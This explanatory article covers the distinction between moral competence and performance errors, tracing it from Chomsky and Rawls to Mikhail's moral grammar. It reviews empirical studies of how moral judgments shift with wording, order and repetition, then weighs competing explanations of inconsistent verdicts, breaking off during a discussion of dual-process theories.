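# Moral competence and performance errors: how to interpret inconsistent moral judgments

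## What moral competence and performance errors are

The distinction between moral competence and moral performance is a proposal in moral philosophy and moral psychology about how to interpret people whose moral judgments conflict. Suppose that Anna reads the following case on a Monday. A nurse has promised the last dose of a drug to a patient who needs all of it to survive. Five more patients then arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of the dose to survive. Anna says that the nurse may break her promise and save the five. On Thursday she reads the same description and says that the nurse may not. She has learned nothing new about the case in the meantime, and nobody has argued with her about it. Her two verdicts about the nurse cannot both be right, but the question here is which of them, if either, shows what Anna's own morality is.

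One answer comes from the study of language. It holds that Anna has a moral competence, a largely unconscious system of principles that her moral judgments draw on, and that this system yields a single verdict about the nurse. On this view, her other verdict is a performance error, a judgment that departs from what her competence yields because of an interfering factor outside it, such as haste or tiredness. If so, Anna's morality is more consistent than her answers. Whether this is true matters to philosophers who test moral theories against people's judgments, because it affects which judgments they should count as evidence.

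### Knowing a language and using it

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the original distinction in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of her language and "performance" for her actual use of it in concrete situations. For example, someone in a hurry might say "The keys to the cabinet is missing". If she hears a recording of herself, she will change "is" to "are" without having to think about it. She knew the rule throughout, but she lost track of "keys" because the singular noun "cabinet" stood next to the verb. No linguist would conclude from the slip that her grammar allows a singular verb after a plural subject, or that it changed between speaking and listening.

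Chomsky proposed that linguists describe an idealized speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention or errors in applying that knowledge. Only such a speaker's use of the language would directly reflect their knowledge of it. Real speech contains false starts and mid-sentence changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the rules a speaker has mastered from imperfect evidence.

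"Performance" therefore covers well-formed sentences as well as mistakes, and competence is only one of the causes of any of them. In *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006) mention some of the other causes, such as whether the speaker is tired or happy, has just quarrelled with her lover, or is addressing a full stadium. Higginbotham (1982) states the consequence in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory*: "Grammar alone explains no behavior at all." Anyone who uses competence to explain an utterance or a moral judgment therefore also needs to give some account of the other causes.

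Linguists also can't simply ask speakers for the rules. Chomsky held that most of the rules are well beyond speakers' conscious awareness, and what speakers report about their own competence may be wrong. For example, every speaker of English can hear that "Him loves her" is not a proper sentence, but few can explain why.

### Rawls's considered judgments

The philosopher John Rawls had begun to sort moral judgments into better and worse evidence before Chomsky's book appeared. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, wanted to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest. He proposed to look for them in the "considered judgments" of competent judges, and he set seven conditions that a judgment must meet to count as considered:

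- The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment for deciding one way.
- The judge must not stand to gain from it personally.
- The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases, and should preferably be an ordinary one of no special difficulty.
- A careful inquiry into the facts must come first, with a fair hearing for everyone concerned.
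- The judge must feel certain of the verdict.
- The verdict must be stable, in the sense that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
- The verdict must be intuitive, which for Rawls meant that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls gave a reason for each condition. Fear and partiality are known obstacles to justice, and a judge who lacks the facts can decide justly only by luck. The last condition protects the procedure, because a judgment derived from a principle is not a fair test of that principle.

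Neither of Anna's verdicts meets these conditions, because the nurse is hypothetical. Even if the nurse were real, the verdicts might fail the stability condition. Rawls wrote that when competent judges decide similar cases one way one day and another way the next, none of their judgments counts as considered. If other competent judges wavered as Anna does, he would have discarded both verdicts and looked for the principles elsewhere, rather than asking which verdict was genuine.

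He also made no claim about what actually causes people's moral judgments, since that was irrelevant to his purpose. He only needed principles that an intelligent person could apply deliberately to reach the same considered judgments, case by case.

The comparison with language arrived twenty years later, in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). There Rawls likened the task of describing a person's sense of justice to that of describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. In both cases, he thought, a correct description would need principles far removed from the precepts that people can recite. Considered judgments now became the judgments in which our moral capacities are most likely to show without distortion, and the list of conditions became shorter. Rawls set aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, judgments that they make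 when upset or frightened, and judgments from which they stand to gain one way or the other. (His method of adjusting such judgments and principles to each other until they agree, reflective equilibrium, has a separate ancestry: it derives, as Mikhail notes in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, from an account of how to justify inductive inference.)

The word "distortion" suggests a capacity with its own output, which fear or self-interest can distort. This idea is much closer to Chomsky than anything in the 1951 paper.

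### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, turned Rawls's comparison into a psychological theory, most fully in his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He uses "moral competence" to mean a person's implicit moral knowledge, in idealized form, and "moral performance" to mean how the person uses that knowledge in actual judgments, together with everything else that affects those judgments. "Knowledge" here means only an implicit system in the mind that the person draws on, not justified true belief, as Martin (2012) points out in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, a critique of the theory.

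Mikhail's main argument for such a system starts from the fact that people can judge an unlimited number of cases they have never met. To use one of Martin's illustrations, someone who has never heard of elder abuse will condemn it at the first example, and further examples are unlikely to change her mind. A finite mind cannot store a verdict for every possible case, so it must contain rules or principles that generate verdicts. Mikhail also thinks that much of this system is innate, but he argues for that separately, and a person could have a moral competence that she had learned from scratch.

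The argument gives fair support to the existence of a system, but much less to the idea that the system has exactly one answer for every case. A finite set of principles can generate an unlimited number of verdicts and still give no verdict, or conflicting verdicts, on some cases. The case of the nurse may be one of these.

Mikhail's own evidence comes from trolley problems, short stories in which someone can save several people by an act that kills one. In one, a bystander named Hank can throw a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one man on a side track instead of five on the main track. In another, Ian can save the five only by throwing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants overwhelmingly accept what Hank does, but only about 10 percent accept what Ian does, according to Phelan's review of *Elements of Moral Cognition*. Mikhail explains the difference by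 a series of unconscious steps. The mind first works out the order of events and what causes what, then which effects are good or bad and which of them the agent intends, and only then applies moral rules. One of these rules, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the agent intends the good effect and not the harm, the good outweighs the harm, and no morally better option is available. The death on the side track is a side effect of what Hank does, whereas Ian uses the heavy man's body as the means of stopping the trolley.

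This explanation can work even if hardly any participants have heard of double effect. Mikhail calls the principles that produce a person's judgments operative principles, and those the person can state express principles. The two may differ, and in the trolley studies the principles that participants professed did not account for their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues draw a comparison with a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball. His brain must somehow compute where the ball will land, though he could not write down the equation for its path. Knowing the equation might not help a spectator make the catch. Anna therefore cannot settle the matter by saying that she believes in keeping promises, because that is an express principle and may have played no part in either of her verdicts.

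Mikhail needs considered judgments to find the operative principles, and he describes them somewhat differently than Rawls did in 1951. According to Martin, Mikhail describes such judgments as immediate and spontaneous, stable, impartial, certain, and resistant to revision under argument. Most of these features also appear in Rawls, but Mikhail drops the requirement that all sides be heard and uses only hypothetical cases. In practice, he also assumes that the most common answer to each trolley problem is the considered one.

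Phelan objects to this assumption, with good reason. In one problem, Ned can divert the trolley onto a loop of track where the body of a heavy man will slow it down; 52 percent of participants said this was impermissible. In another, Oscar can divert it onto a loop where a large object will slow it down, but a man standing in front of the object will die; 62 percent said this was permissible. Mikhail treats these majority answers as the considered judgments, and double effect then fits both. Yet the two patterns of response are similar, and 52 percent is barely a majority. Judgments about grammar are much stronger evidence, because ordinary speakers overwhelmingly agree about which sentences are well formed. In any case, a majority doesn't show which of Anna's two answers came from her competence, because it only measures how answers divide between people.

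### The interpretive move

To get from Anna's two answers to a claim about her morality, a defender of moral competence has to take three steps.

1. Two of her judgments conflict.
2. She has a moral competence, and it yields one verdict on the case.
3. The other verdict is the work of an interfering factor, and therefore a performance error.

The first step takes some care, because two judgments conflict only if they concern the same case, or two cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect, with the same acts and omissions, the same intentions, and the same outcomes for the same people. If Monday's description, but not Thursday's, had added that the first patient was willing to give up his dose, Anna could have given both answers without inconsistency. The next step is the assumption that the whole interpretation depends on, and, as noted above, the argument from unlimited new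 cases does not establish it.

Mikhail names several candidates for the last step, among them emotional duress, self-interest, confusion and physical discomfort. Martin gives the example of someone who misjudges a case because its description is extremely complicated, but judges a simpler case with the same moral features differently. In his second example, someone regards a social arrangement as plainly unjust until she is in a position to profit from it. Calling either judgment a performance error makes the causal claim that the person would have judged otherwise without the complicated description or the prospect of profit. In 1951, Rawls could discard a judgment because the conditions were poor, without having to claim what the judge would have concluded in better ones.

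Most days contain something that could interfere with a moral judgment, but its presence does not show that it changed the judgment. Suppose Anna had come off a double shift on Monday and skimmed the description while her phone rang. We could blame Monday's verdict on this and conclude that Thursday's verdict, that the nurse must not break the promise, reflects her competence. But suppose also that a friend had broken a promise to Anna on Thursday morning, and that she was still angry when she read about the nurse. By the same three steps, we could blame Thursday's verdict on her anger and conclude that Monday's reflects her competence.

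This difficulty hardly arises with the slip about the keys, because the speaker disowns her sentence as soon as she hears it, and everyone else agrees with her. Anna may disown Monday's verdict on Thursday, but she might have disowned Thursday's verdict just as readily if someone had shown it to her on Monday. Mikhail holds that the theory of competence has to come before the theory of performance, so researchers must at first sort judgments into sound ones and errors without a worked-out account of how errors come about. Critics can then charge them with theory-dependence, meaning that they use the theory to help choose the judgments that are supposed to test it.

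### Competence as a skill

In everyday speech, a morally competent person is good at moral judgment. She notices what is at stake and weighs it fairly. Other people lack this ability to some degree, including well-meaning people with decent principles who keep misreading situations. The technical sense is different, and people confuse the two partly because of the word itself. Higginbotham thought Chomsky's terms were unfortunate because "competence" suggests a skill and "performance" suggests behaviour that falls short of it, whereas Chomsky meant to contrast what people know with what they do.

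Rawls used "competent" in something like its everyday sense. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* describes a competent moral judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence and knows the relevant facts. Such a judge looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. A person can have more or less of each of these qualities. Rawls deliberately did not define competent judges by their verdicts or principles, because he wanted the fact that such judges seem to follow a principle to count in its favour.

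If Mikhail's theory is right, every normal adult has a moral competence, just as every native speaker has a grammar, but this doesn't guarantee that its principles are good. A man's operative principles might give no weight to the interests of anyone outside his own clan. If he judges that a stranger's death does not matter when he is rested, calm and has nothing to gain, his judgment is appalling, but it is not a performance error, because it follows from his competence. If exhaustion made him pity the stranger, and his principles played no part, that response would be a performance error.

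## How much moral judgments change with wording, order and repetition

Anna gave two answers to the same description on different days. Other people's answers depend on the words of a description, or on what they read before it. Psychologists study these three kinds of inconsistency with different experiments, so each needs its own definition:

- Between wordings: a person gives one verdict on a case, but would have given an incompatible one if the description had stated the same facts in other words.
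- Between orders: a person gives one verdict on a case, but would have given an incompatible one if she had read the same cases in a different sequence.
- Between occasions: a person gives incompatible verdicts on the same description at two different times, although she has read the same cases in the same sequence and has met no new information or argument.

A change caused by wording is a framing effect, and a change caused by sequence is an order effect, though some philosophers call both framing effects. The word "incompatible" matters because someone who rates an act 6 out of 7 for wrongness one day and 7 the next has not contradicted herself. The words "would have" matter because, in most experiments on wording and order, each participant sees only one version, so nobody observes the second verdict.

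### Different words

The best-known experiment on wording is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, and B and D are the same gamble, yet 72 percent of the first group chose A and only 22 percent of the second chose C.

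Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill tried a similar contrast on the trolley problem in 1996. They found that people were more willing to turn the trolley onto the side track when they read about saving the five than about killing the one. According to Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, all the participants knew that five people would live and one would die. Both experiments asked people what they would choose or do, so neither is quite a test of moral judgment. A person can favour Program A without thinking that it would be wrong to choose B.

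McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave the two descriptions to different groups, the groups' answers differed on average by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). But small studies with small effects were suspiciously rare, and many results were only just statistically significant. Both patterns suggest that journals or researchers had filtered out weak results. When McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical missing results, the effect fell to d = 0.22.

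If a yes-or-no question divides people about evenly and their underlying leanings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would move about 20 percent of the answers from one side to the other, and an effect of 0.22 would move about 9 percent. The most famous framing effect, in the disease problem, was a gap of 50 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to the usual size.

The meta-analysis also covers a narrow range of cases for its size. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it, such as versions with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Only about 15 percent came from other moral questions. The effect was similar in scenarios where no lives were at risk (d = 0.43, against 0.51 where lives were at risk), but only 25 results came from such scenarios. Some critics also doubt that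 "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" give readers the same information. If they don't, people who answer the two wordings differently may not be inconsistent.

The same doubt arises when the wording changes who acts. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) found that 90 percent of participants called it permissible for "John" to turn the trolley, but only 65 percent called it permissible for "you" to do so. Demaree-Cotton argues that these may be different cases, because readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities but nothing about John's. For example, a reader could reasonably trust John to hit the right switch without trusting themselves to do it.

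Researchers can also keep the case fixed and change the wording of the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave 740 American adults 15 short stories on topics such as trolleys, lies, drunk driving and cannibalism. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of them saw "morally" before the adjective. The choice of adjective made little difference, with average ratings ranging from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Adding "morally" lowered average ratings by about 0.2. It had the largest effect on stories about disgusting ways of eating, where the average fell from 4.09 to 3.37.

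O'Hara and colleagues took this as good news for research on moral judgment, and as compatible with a universal moral grammar of the kind Mikhail proposes. It at least doesn't count against his proposal. If people's verdicts had varied greatly with the choice of adjective, it would be hard to believe that one system of principles produced them. But "wrong" and "blameworthy" mean different things, so even a large difference between people's verdicts on the two would not have shown that anyone was inconsistent.

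### Different orders

Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of their cases. According to Demaree-Cotton's summary, order affected judgments about only some versions of the trolley problem, including the switch version, and only when similar cases came before them.

Later experiments also found order effects in the switch case. In Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), 94 percent of people accepted turning the trolley if they read that case first, but only 78 percent did if they had already read about pushing a man off the footbridge. The share who thought turning the trolley was obligatory fell from 34 to 11 percent. Order made no significant difference to verdicts on the footbridge case.

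Liao, Wiegmann, Alexander and Vong (2012) tested a loop case like Ned's. Of the participants who read the switch case first, 34 percent denied that redirecting the trolley in the loop case was permissible, compared with 56 percent of those who read the footbridge case first. This is a difficulty for Mikhail's reliance on majority answers, because the majority answer depended on which case came first.

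Some of these experiments were small. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) reported one of the largest effects: 32 percent of people in one order and 68 percent in the other said that the trolley should not be turned. Each order had only 25 people, so these figures amount to 8 people and 17. The experiment by O'Hara and colleagues gives firmer evidence because it was much larger. Participants rated three trolley cases, and their average disapproval of the switch case was 3.73 out of 9 when it came first and 4.90 when it came last. In the same cases, the choice among the four adjectives made no significant difference overall.

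Order can also affect judgments about everyday wrongs. Haidt and Baron (1996) told participants about Nick, who sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a likely defect. Kathy is a stranger in one version, an acquaintance in another, and a friend in a third. When the version with the stranger came first, 88 percent of participants rated the lie as worse if Kathy was a friend. When the version with the friend came first, only 66 percent did. Training in moral philosophy does not seem to prevent such effects, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found order and framing effects among academic philosophers.

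Moral judgments can also depend on what people compare a case with. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people considered the two acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they considered the acts side by side, the ranking reversed. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) repeatedly gave 179 people the footbridge case while the number of lives at stake rose and then fell. Most gave the same answer throughout, but 24.6 percent did not. Some of those people switched at a threshold, which is consistent, because saving a hundred people may justify what saving five does not. Others showed hysteresis, which means they switched at a different number depending on whether the numbers were rising or falling. Only this second group gave different answers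 to the same number, so the share of inconsistent people was below 24.6 percent.

Order seems to have less influence on what people regard as a reason. James Andow (2018) asked people whether the man's death counted against pushing him, rather than whether pushing him was permissible. Their answers hardly changed with the order of the cases or with a switch from "Abigail" to "you". In one experiment only 72 percent agreed that the death counted against pushing, which seems low for such an obvious point. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some participants thought the question was about the overall verdict. When he reran two of the experiments with wording that ruled out this reading, agreement rose to about 90 percent. Perhaps, then, Anna is quite sure that a broken promise counts against the nurse and that five lives count in her favour, and wavers only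 over which matters more.

### Different days

The most direct test of consistency is to ask the same question again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave participants six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to save five people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it, then rated the same dilemmas in the same order six to eight days later. Only the characters' names changed, to make participants less likely to remember their first answers. The analysis covered 288 people.

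On average across the dilemmas, 49 percent of participants gave a different rating the second time. Many of these changes were only in degree, but 14 percent of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and another 11 percent moved onto or off it. Those who crossed the midpoint moved 3.56 points on average, so most were not just making small shifts around the middle. The share who crossed ranged from 8 percent in a dilemma about a transplant to 20 percent in one about gas.

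Most of the changes look more like wavering than like learning. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, most of their new verdicts should have lasted. But those who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds were much more likely than others to cross it again. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings. Reasons that people forget, or never notice, could account for some of the rest.

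The usual statistic for stability over time is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which was 0.66 in this study. Helzer and colleagues (2017) had found the same figure with five dilemmas and yes-or-no answers, and called participants' judgments highly consistent. Whether 0.66 is high depends on what we want to know, because a correlation mostly measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If every participant moved two points towards "should not", the correlation would be 1, although many of them would have reversed their verdicts.

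The evidence so far suggests that judgments about dilemmas are not unusually unstable, even though dilemmas are designed to be hard. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared these judgments with answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements and found similar stability on three measures.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) repeated their questions far more often, asking participants in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the controversial cases, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time. This is close to the rate at which participants crossed the midpoint in the dilemmas, though the subject was quite different. The order of the questions varied between sessions, so some of these changes may be order effects. People may also become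 more consistent with practice. In the experiments in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), repeated evaluation made participants' judgments of morally equivalent cases more consistent.

### From groups to individuals

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had two answers from each person, so they could count the people who changed their answers. Tversky and Kahneman had only one answer from each person, so their figures show only that the wording changed the choices of at least 50 percent of people (72 minus 22).

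Suppose that the two groups are alike. A share *a* of the population would choose the sure option if they read about lives saved, but not if they read about deaths. Another share, *b*, might do the opposite. Everyone else would choose the same option either way. The share choosing the sure option then differs between the groups by *a* − *b*, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, while the share of people who would change their choice is *a* + *b*. Unless *b* is zero, more people would change than the difference between the groups suggests.

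The percentages do set an upper limit on the share of people who would change their answer. If *p* and *q* are the shares giving a certain answer in the two groups, the limit is the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. For the disease problem, this gives a range from 50 to 94 percent. The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the order effects above, ignoring sampling error.

| Judgment | First group | Second group | Difference | Share who would change |
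|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the sure programme (lives saved / deaths) | 72% | 22% | 50 points | 50–94% |
| Lying to a friend is worse (stranger first / friend first) | 88% | 66% | 22 points | 22–46% |
| Turning the trolley is acceptable (switch first / footbridge first) | 94% | 78% | 16 points | 16–28% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable (switch first / footbridge first) | 46% | 48% | 2 points | 2–94% |

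Lanteri and colleagues found no significant order effect on the footbridge case (last row), but a comparison of averages can't establish whether nearly everyone would have given the same verdict in either order or nearly everyone would have changed it. The second possibility is far-fetched, since the order would have to push two large groups of people in opposite directions.

One remedy is to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that tested the same people twice, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong exaggerated when they described all earlier work on moral framing as comparing different groups.

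In this design, Anna might read one wording on Monday and another on Thursday, and give different verdicts. Since she wavers even when the wording stays the same, we can't assume that the new wording changed her mind. Researchers would need to know how often people like her change their answers when they reread the same wording, and then see whether a new wording makes them change more often.

### Do these effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

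The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used the evidence on wording and order in 2008 to attack moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference.
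2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in any circumstances where they are subject to framing effects.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that they are.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified without such confirmation.

He counts order effects as framing effects here. The second premise rests on the claim that wording and order don't affect whether an act is wrong. If someone would condemn an act described one way and approve of it described another way, at least one of those verdicts must be mistaken, even if we can't tell which.

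The argument is about whether people's verdicts are true, and it works equally well whatever makes them change. A defender of moral competence could therefore accept it. If performance errors are common, the verdicts people give may be unreliable even though the principles behind them are sound. But this would not help an intuitionist much, because an intuitionist needs to be able to trust the verdicts.

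Demaree-Cotton objects to the second premise because a process can be subject to an influence that rarely changes its result. She argues that reliability depends on how likely the wording or order is to determine a person's verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong named no exact acceptable limit, but he thought a 45 percent chance of error was clearly too high. Demaree-Cotton collected studies of moral judgment that reported percentages and subtracted one group's percentage from the other's. Among the 30 significant effects, the average difference was about 20 percentage points. She concluded that about 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same even where framing effects occur, and suggested that this might well be reliable enough.

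Only four of her 30 effects were larger than 30 points. Three came from the experiment with 25 people in each order, and the fourth from a comparison between "you" and a named character. She also points out that most of the studies used strange and difficult dilemmas. Outside morality, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong views on a question, so she expects everyday moral judgments to be more stable. This is plausible, but the experiment about Nick's car shows that judgments about a familiar kind of wrong can also be unstable.

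McDonald and colleagues object to the subtraction in Demaree-Cotton's reply, which is its weak point, because a difference between groups is not the chance that the framing determined a randomly chosen person's judgment. Her 20 percent is a minimum, since her calculation assumes that the framing would move nobody's judgment against the general trend.

However, correcting this does not support the claim that the chance of error is near 45 percent. A person whose verdict depends on the wording is right under one wording and wrong under the other, so she is wrong half the time if both wordings are equally common. If 20 percent of people would change their verdicts, then framing causes errors in about 10 percent of judgments. For the figure to reach 45 percent, 90 percent of people would have to change their verdicts. In the switch case, at most 28 percent could have changed theirs, which limits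 the errors from order to about 14 percent.

Demaree-Cotton is therefore right that the evidence does not show error on the scale of Sinnott-Armstrong's example. But framing is only one source of error, and people who give the same verdict in every wording may be wrong every time. Sinnott-Armstrong could also say that a much lower error rate is still too high. McDonald and colleagues argue this, on the grounds that the reliability we should demand depends on what is at stake. An error rate that hardly matters in a questionnaire might be unacceptable in a hospital, and we cannot determine by experiment what rate is acceptable.

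Demaree-Cotton notes that her 20 percent could mean that everyone's judgments depend on the framing a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always affected and the rest never are. She suspects that the truth lies somewhere in between. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of repeated dilemmas provides some indirect evidence. Between the first two rounds, 46 percent of participants never crossed the midpoint, 33 percent crossed it on one dilemma, 16 percent on two, and only about 5 percent on three or more. If the same is true of wording and order, unstable verdicts come mostly from many people who waver occasionally rather than from a few who waver on everything.

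## Six explanations of an inconsistent judgment

Anna's two verdicts about the nurse could have come about in at least six ways:

- Noise: she misjudged at random on one of the days, as she might occasionally add up a bill wrongly.
- Interference: something outside her competence, such as anger about a friend's broken promise, pushed one verdict in a particular direction.
- Different questions: she took the description to mean one thing on Monday and another on Thursday.
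- Learning: in between, she came across something that gave her a reason to judge the nurse differently.
- Conflict: her competence contains a principle about promises and a principle about saving lives, and they disagree about the nurse.
- Construction: she had no view of the case until someone asked her, and she put together a new verdict each time.

Only noise and interference would make one of the verdicts a performance error. If Anna answered two different questions, her verdicts do not conflict, and if she had learned something, her second verdict would be a change of mind. If the explanation is conflict or construction, her competence yields no single verdict on the nurse for either answer to depart from. We stipulated at the start that Anna learned nothing new, but a researcher who has only her two answers doesn't know that. To choose between the explanations, the researcher has to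 find something that only one of them predicts.

### Noise and interference

Suppose that a share *p* of people have a competence that permits an act, and that everyone reports the opposite of their underlying verdict with probability *e*. The share who call the act permissible will then be *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. If *p* is 90 percent and *e* is 10 percent, this is 82 percent. The formula doesn't depend on wording or order, so two large groups who read different versions should give the same mix of answers, even though many individuals would change theirs if asked again. Such noise can be present in any experiment, and measuring it takes repeated questions. A confusing version could raise *e*, but as long as people report their underlying verdict more often than not, this would only move the answers towards an even split. Noise therefore can't turn a majority in favour of an act into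 a majority against it.

Interference pushes judgments in a particular direction. If anger made Anna side with the patient to whom the nurse had made a promise, other people who are angry about a broken promise should lean the same way, and Anna should return to her other verdict when she calms down. If her verdict were due to noise, we would have no reason to expect either result.

In *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010), the philosopher Joshua Knobe distinguishes three things researchers might mean when they posit a competence and factors that interfere with it. They might mean that people have a special capacity for a certain kind of judgment, and that other processes intrude on it. They might mean that people have a mental representation of the right criteria but sometimes misapply it. Or they might mean only that people would answer differently if they had enough mental resources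 and were free of certain biases.

Knobe's own experiments show how hard it can be to tell an interfering factor from part of the competence. Participants read about a chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. Most say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme will help the environment instead, and the chairman cares just as little, most say that he helped it unintentionally. One possible explanation is that people's understanding of intention has nothing to do with morality, but their disapproval of the chairman interferes when they apply it. Knobe argues that the evidence favours another explanation, that moral considerations are part of the competence itself. Whichever view is right, a factor does not count as interference just because it changes people's verdicts. Someone who blames Anna's anger therefore also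 needs a reason to think that anger has no place in her moral competence.

### Different questions and learning

The disease problem is the best-studied case in which people may understand two wordings as two different questions. The psychologist David Mandel (2014) argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On this reading, the sure programme saves 200 people or more under the first wording and 200 or fewer under the second. The gamble saves 200 on average under both. Someone who just wants to save as many people as possible should then choose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, which is what most people do.

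If Mandel is right, the effect should depend on how people read the numbers. As the research blog Data Colada explains, he predicted that adding the word "exactly" would eliminate the effect, and in his own experiments it did. In a further experiment, he gave participants a scenario involving 600 people in a war-torn region and asked what they thought the numbers meant. Sixty-four percent chose "at least", and the effect of wording depended strongly on which reading participants chose.

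Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) replied with an experiment that removed the ambiguity before participants chose. They used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach participants that the unstated number was whatever remained of the total, so saving 200 out of 600 meant that the other 400 would die. The wording still strongly affected the choices of participants who had understood this. The "at least" reading may therefore contribute to the effect, but the effect can occur without it.

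Even people who read the numbers as minimums may be making a mistake. *Rationalising Framing Effects* argues that readers should take a number as a minimum only if the number expression means that, either by convention or in its context. If "200" doesn't mean "at least 200" here, readers who take it that way have made a reasonable choice about a different situation from the one described. Their choices would be consistent, but a poor guide to what they think about the situation in the text.

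Learning is a natural explanation of order effects, because people who read a case second have already read something else. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, divide order effects into two kinds. In an updating effect, people judge each case as they read it, so those who read the cases in different orders have different information when they judge the same case. In a genuine ordering effect, people judge only after they have read everything, so they all have the same information, but in a different order.

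Horne and Livengood use this distinction against the argument that order effects make intuitions unreliable. They say there is good evidence of updating effects, but that revising a judgment in the light of an earlier case is not in itself a sign of unreliability. They consider the evidence of genuine ordering effects weak. If such effects did show that a kind of judgment was unreliable, they argue, we would also have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning, because order affects them too. They conclude that we can't assume an earlier case is irrelevant to a later one, though they don't claim that updating is always reasonable.

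If people are learning from the cases, the difference between the two orders should appear partway through and disappear once everyone has read everything, because under the standard Bayesian rule for revising beliefs, the order of the evidence does not affect the final belief. (The prediction is not strict, because order can matter under Jeffrey conditionalization, a more general rule that covers uncertain evidence.) What people learn should also last. Horne and other colleagues found some evidence of this with the transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Participants who had agreed with a utilitarian principle agreed with it less after judging this case, and the change lasted for several hours. According to Horne and Livengood, participants could hardly have been adjusting a remembered rating, because the scale had labels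 only at its ends, and the principle and the case appeared among many others.

### Conflict and construction

*The psychology of moral reasoning* (Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2008) argues that people's moral beliefs are neither complete nor consistent. If so, Anna may have two conflicting verdicts on the nurse, or no verdict.

Dual-process theories are the best-known accounts of how a person could have two sources of moral judgment. They hold that moral judgments come from two or more independent processes. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* explains that these processes can give opposite verdicts on a single case. In the version Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed in 2001, the thought of pushing a man to his death to save others triggers an automatic emotional aversion. Throwing a switch is less personal, so people reason about how many lives it would save. Greene's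 team found that the two kinds of case activated different regions of the brain. They also reported that people who approved of pushing took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome the emotion first. Bucciarelli and colleagues note that other researchers did not find this delay after removing some flaws from the materials.

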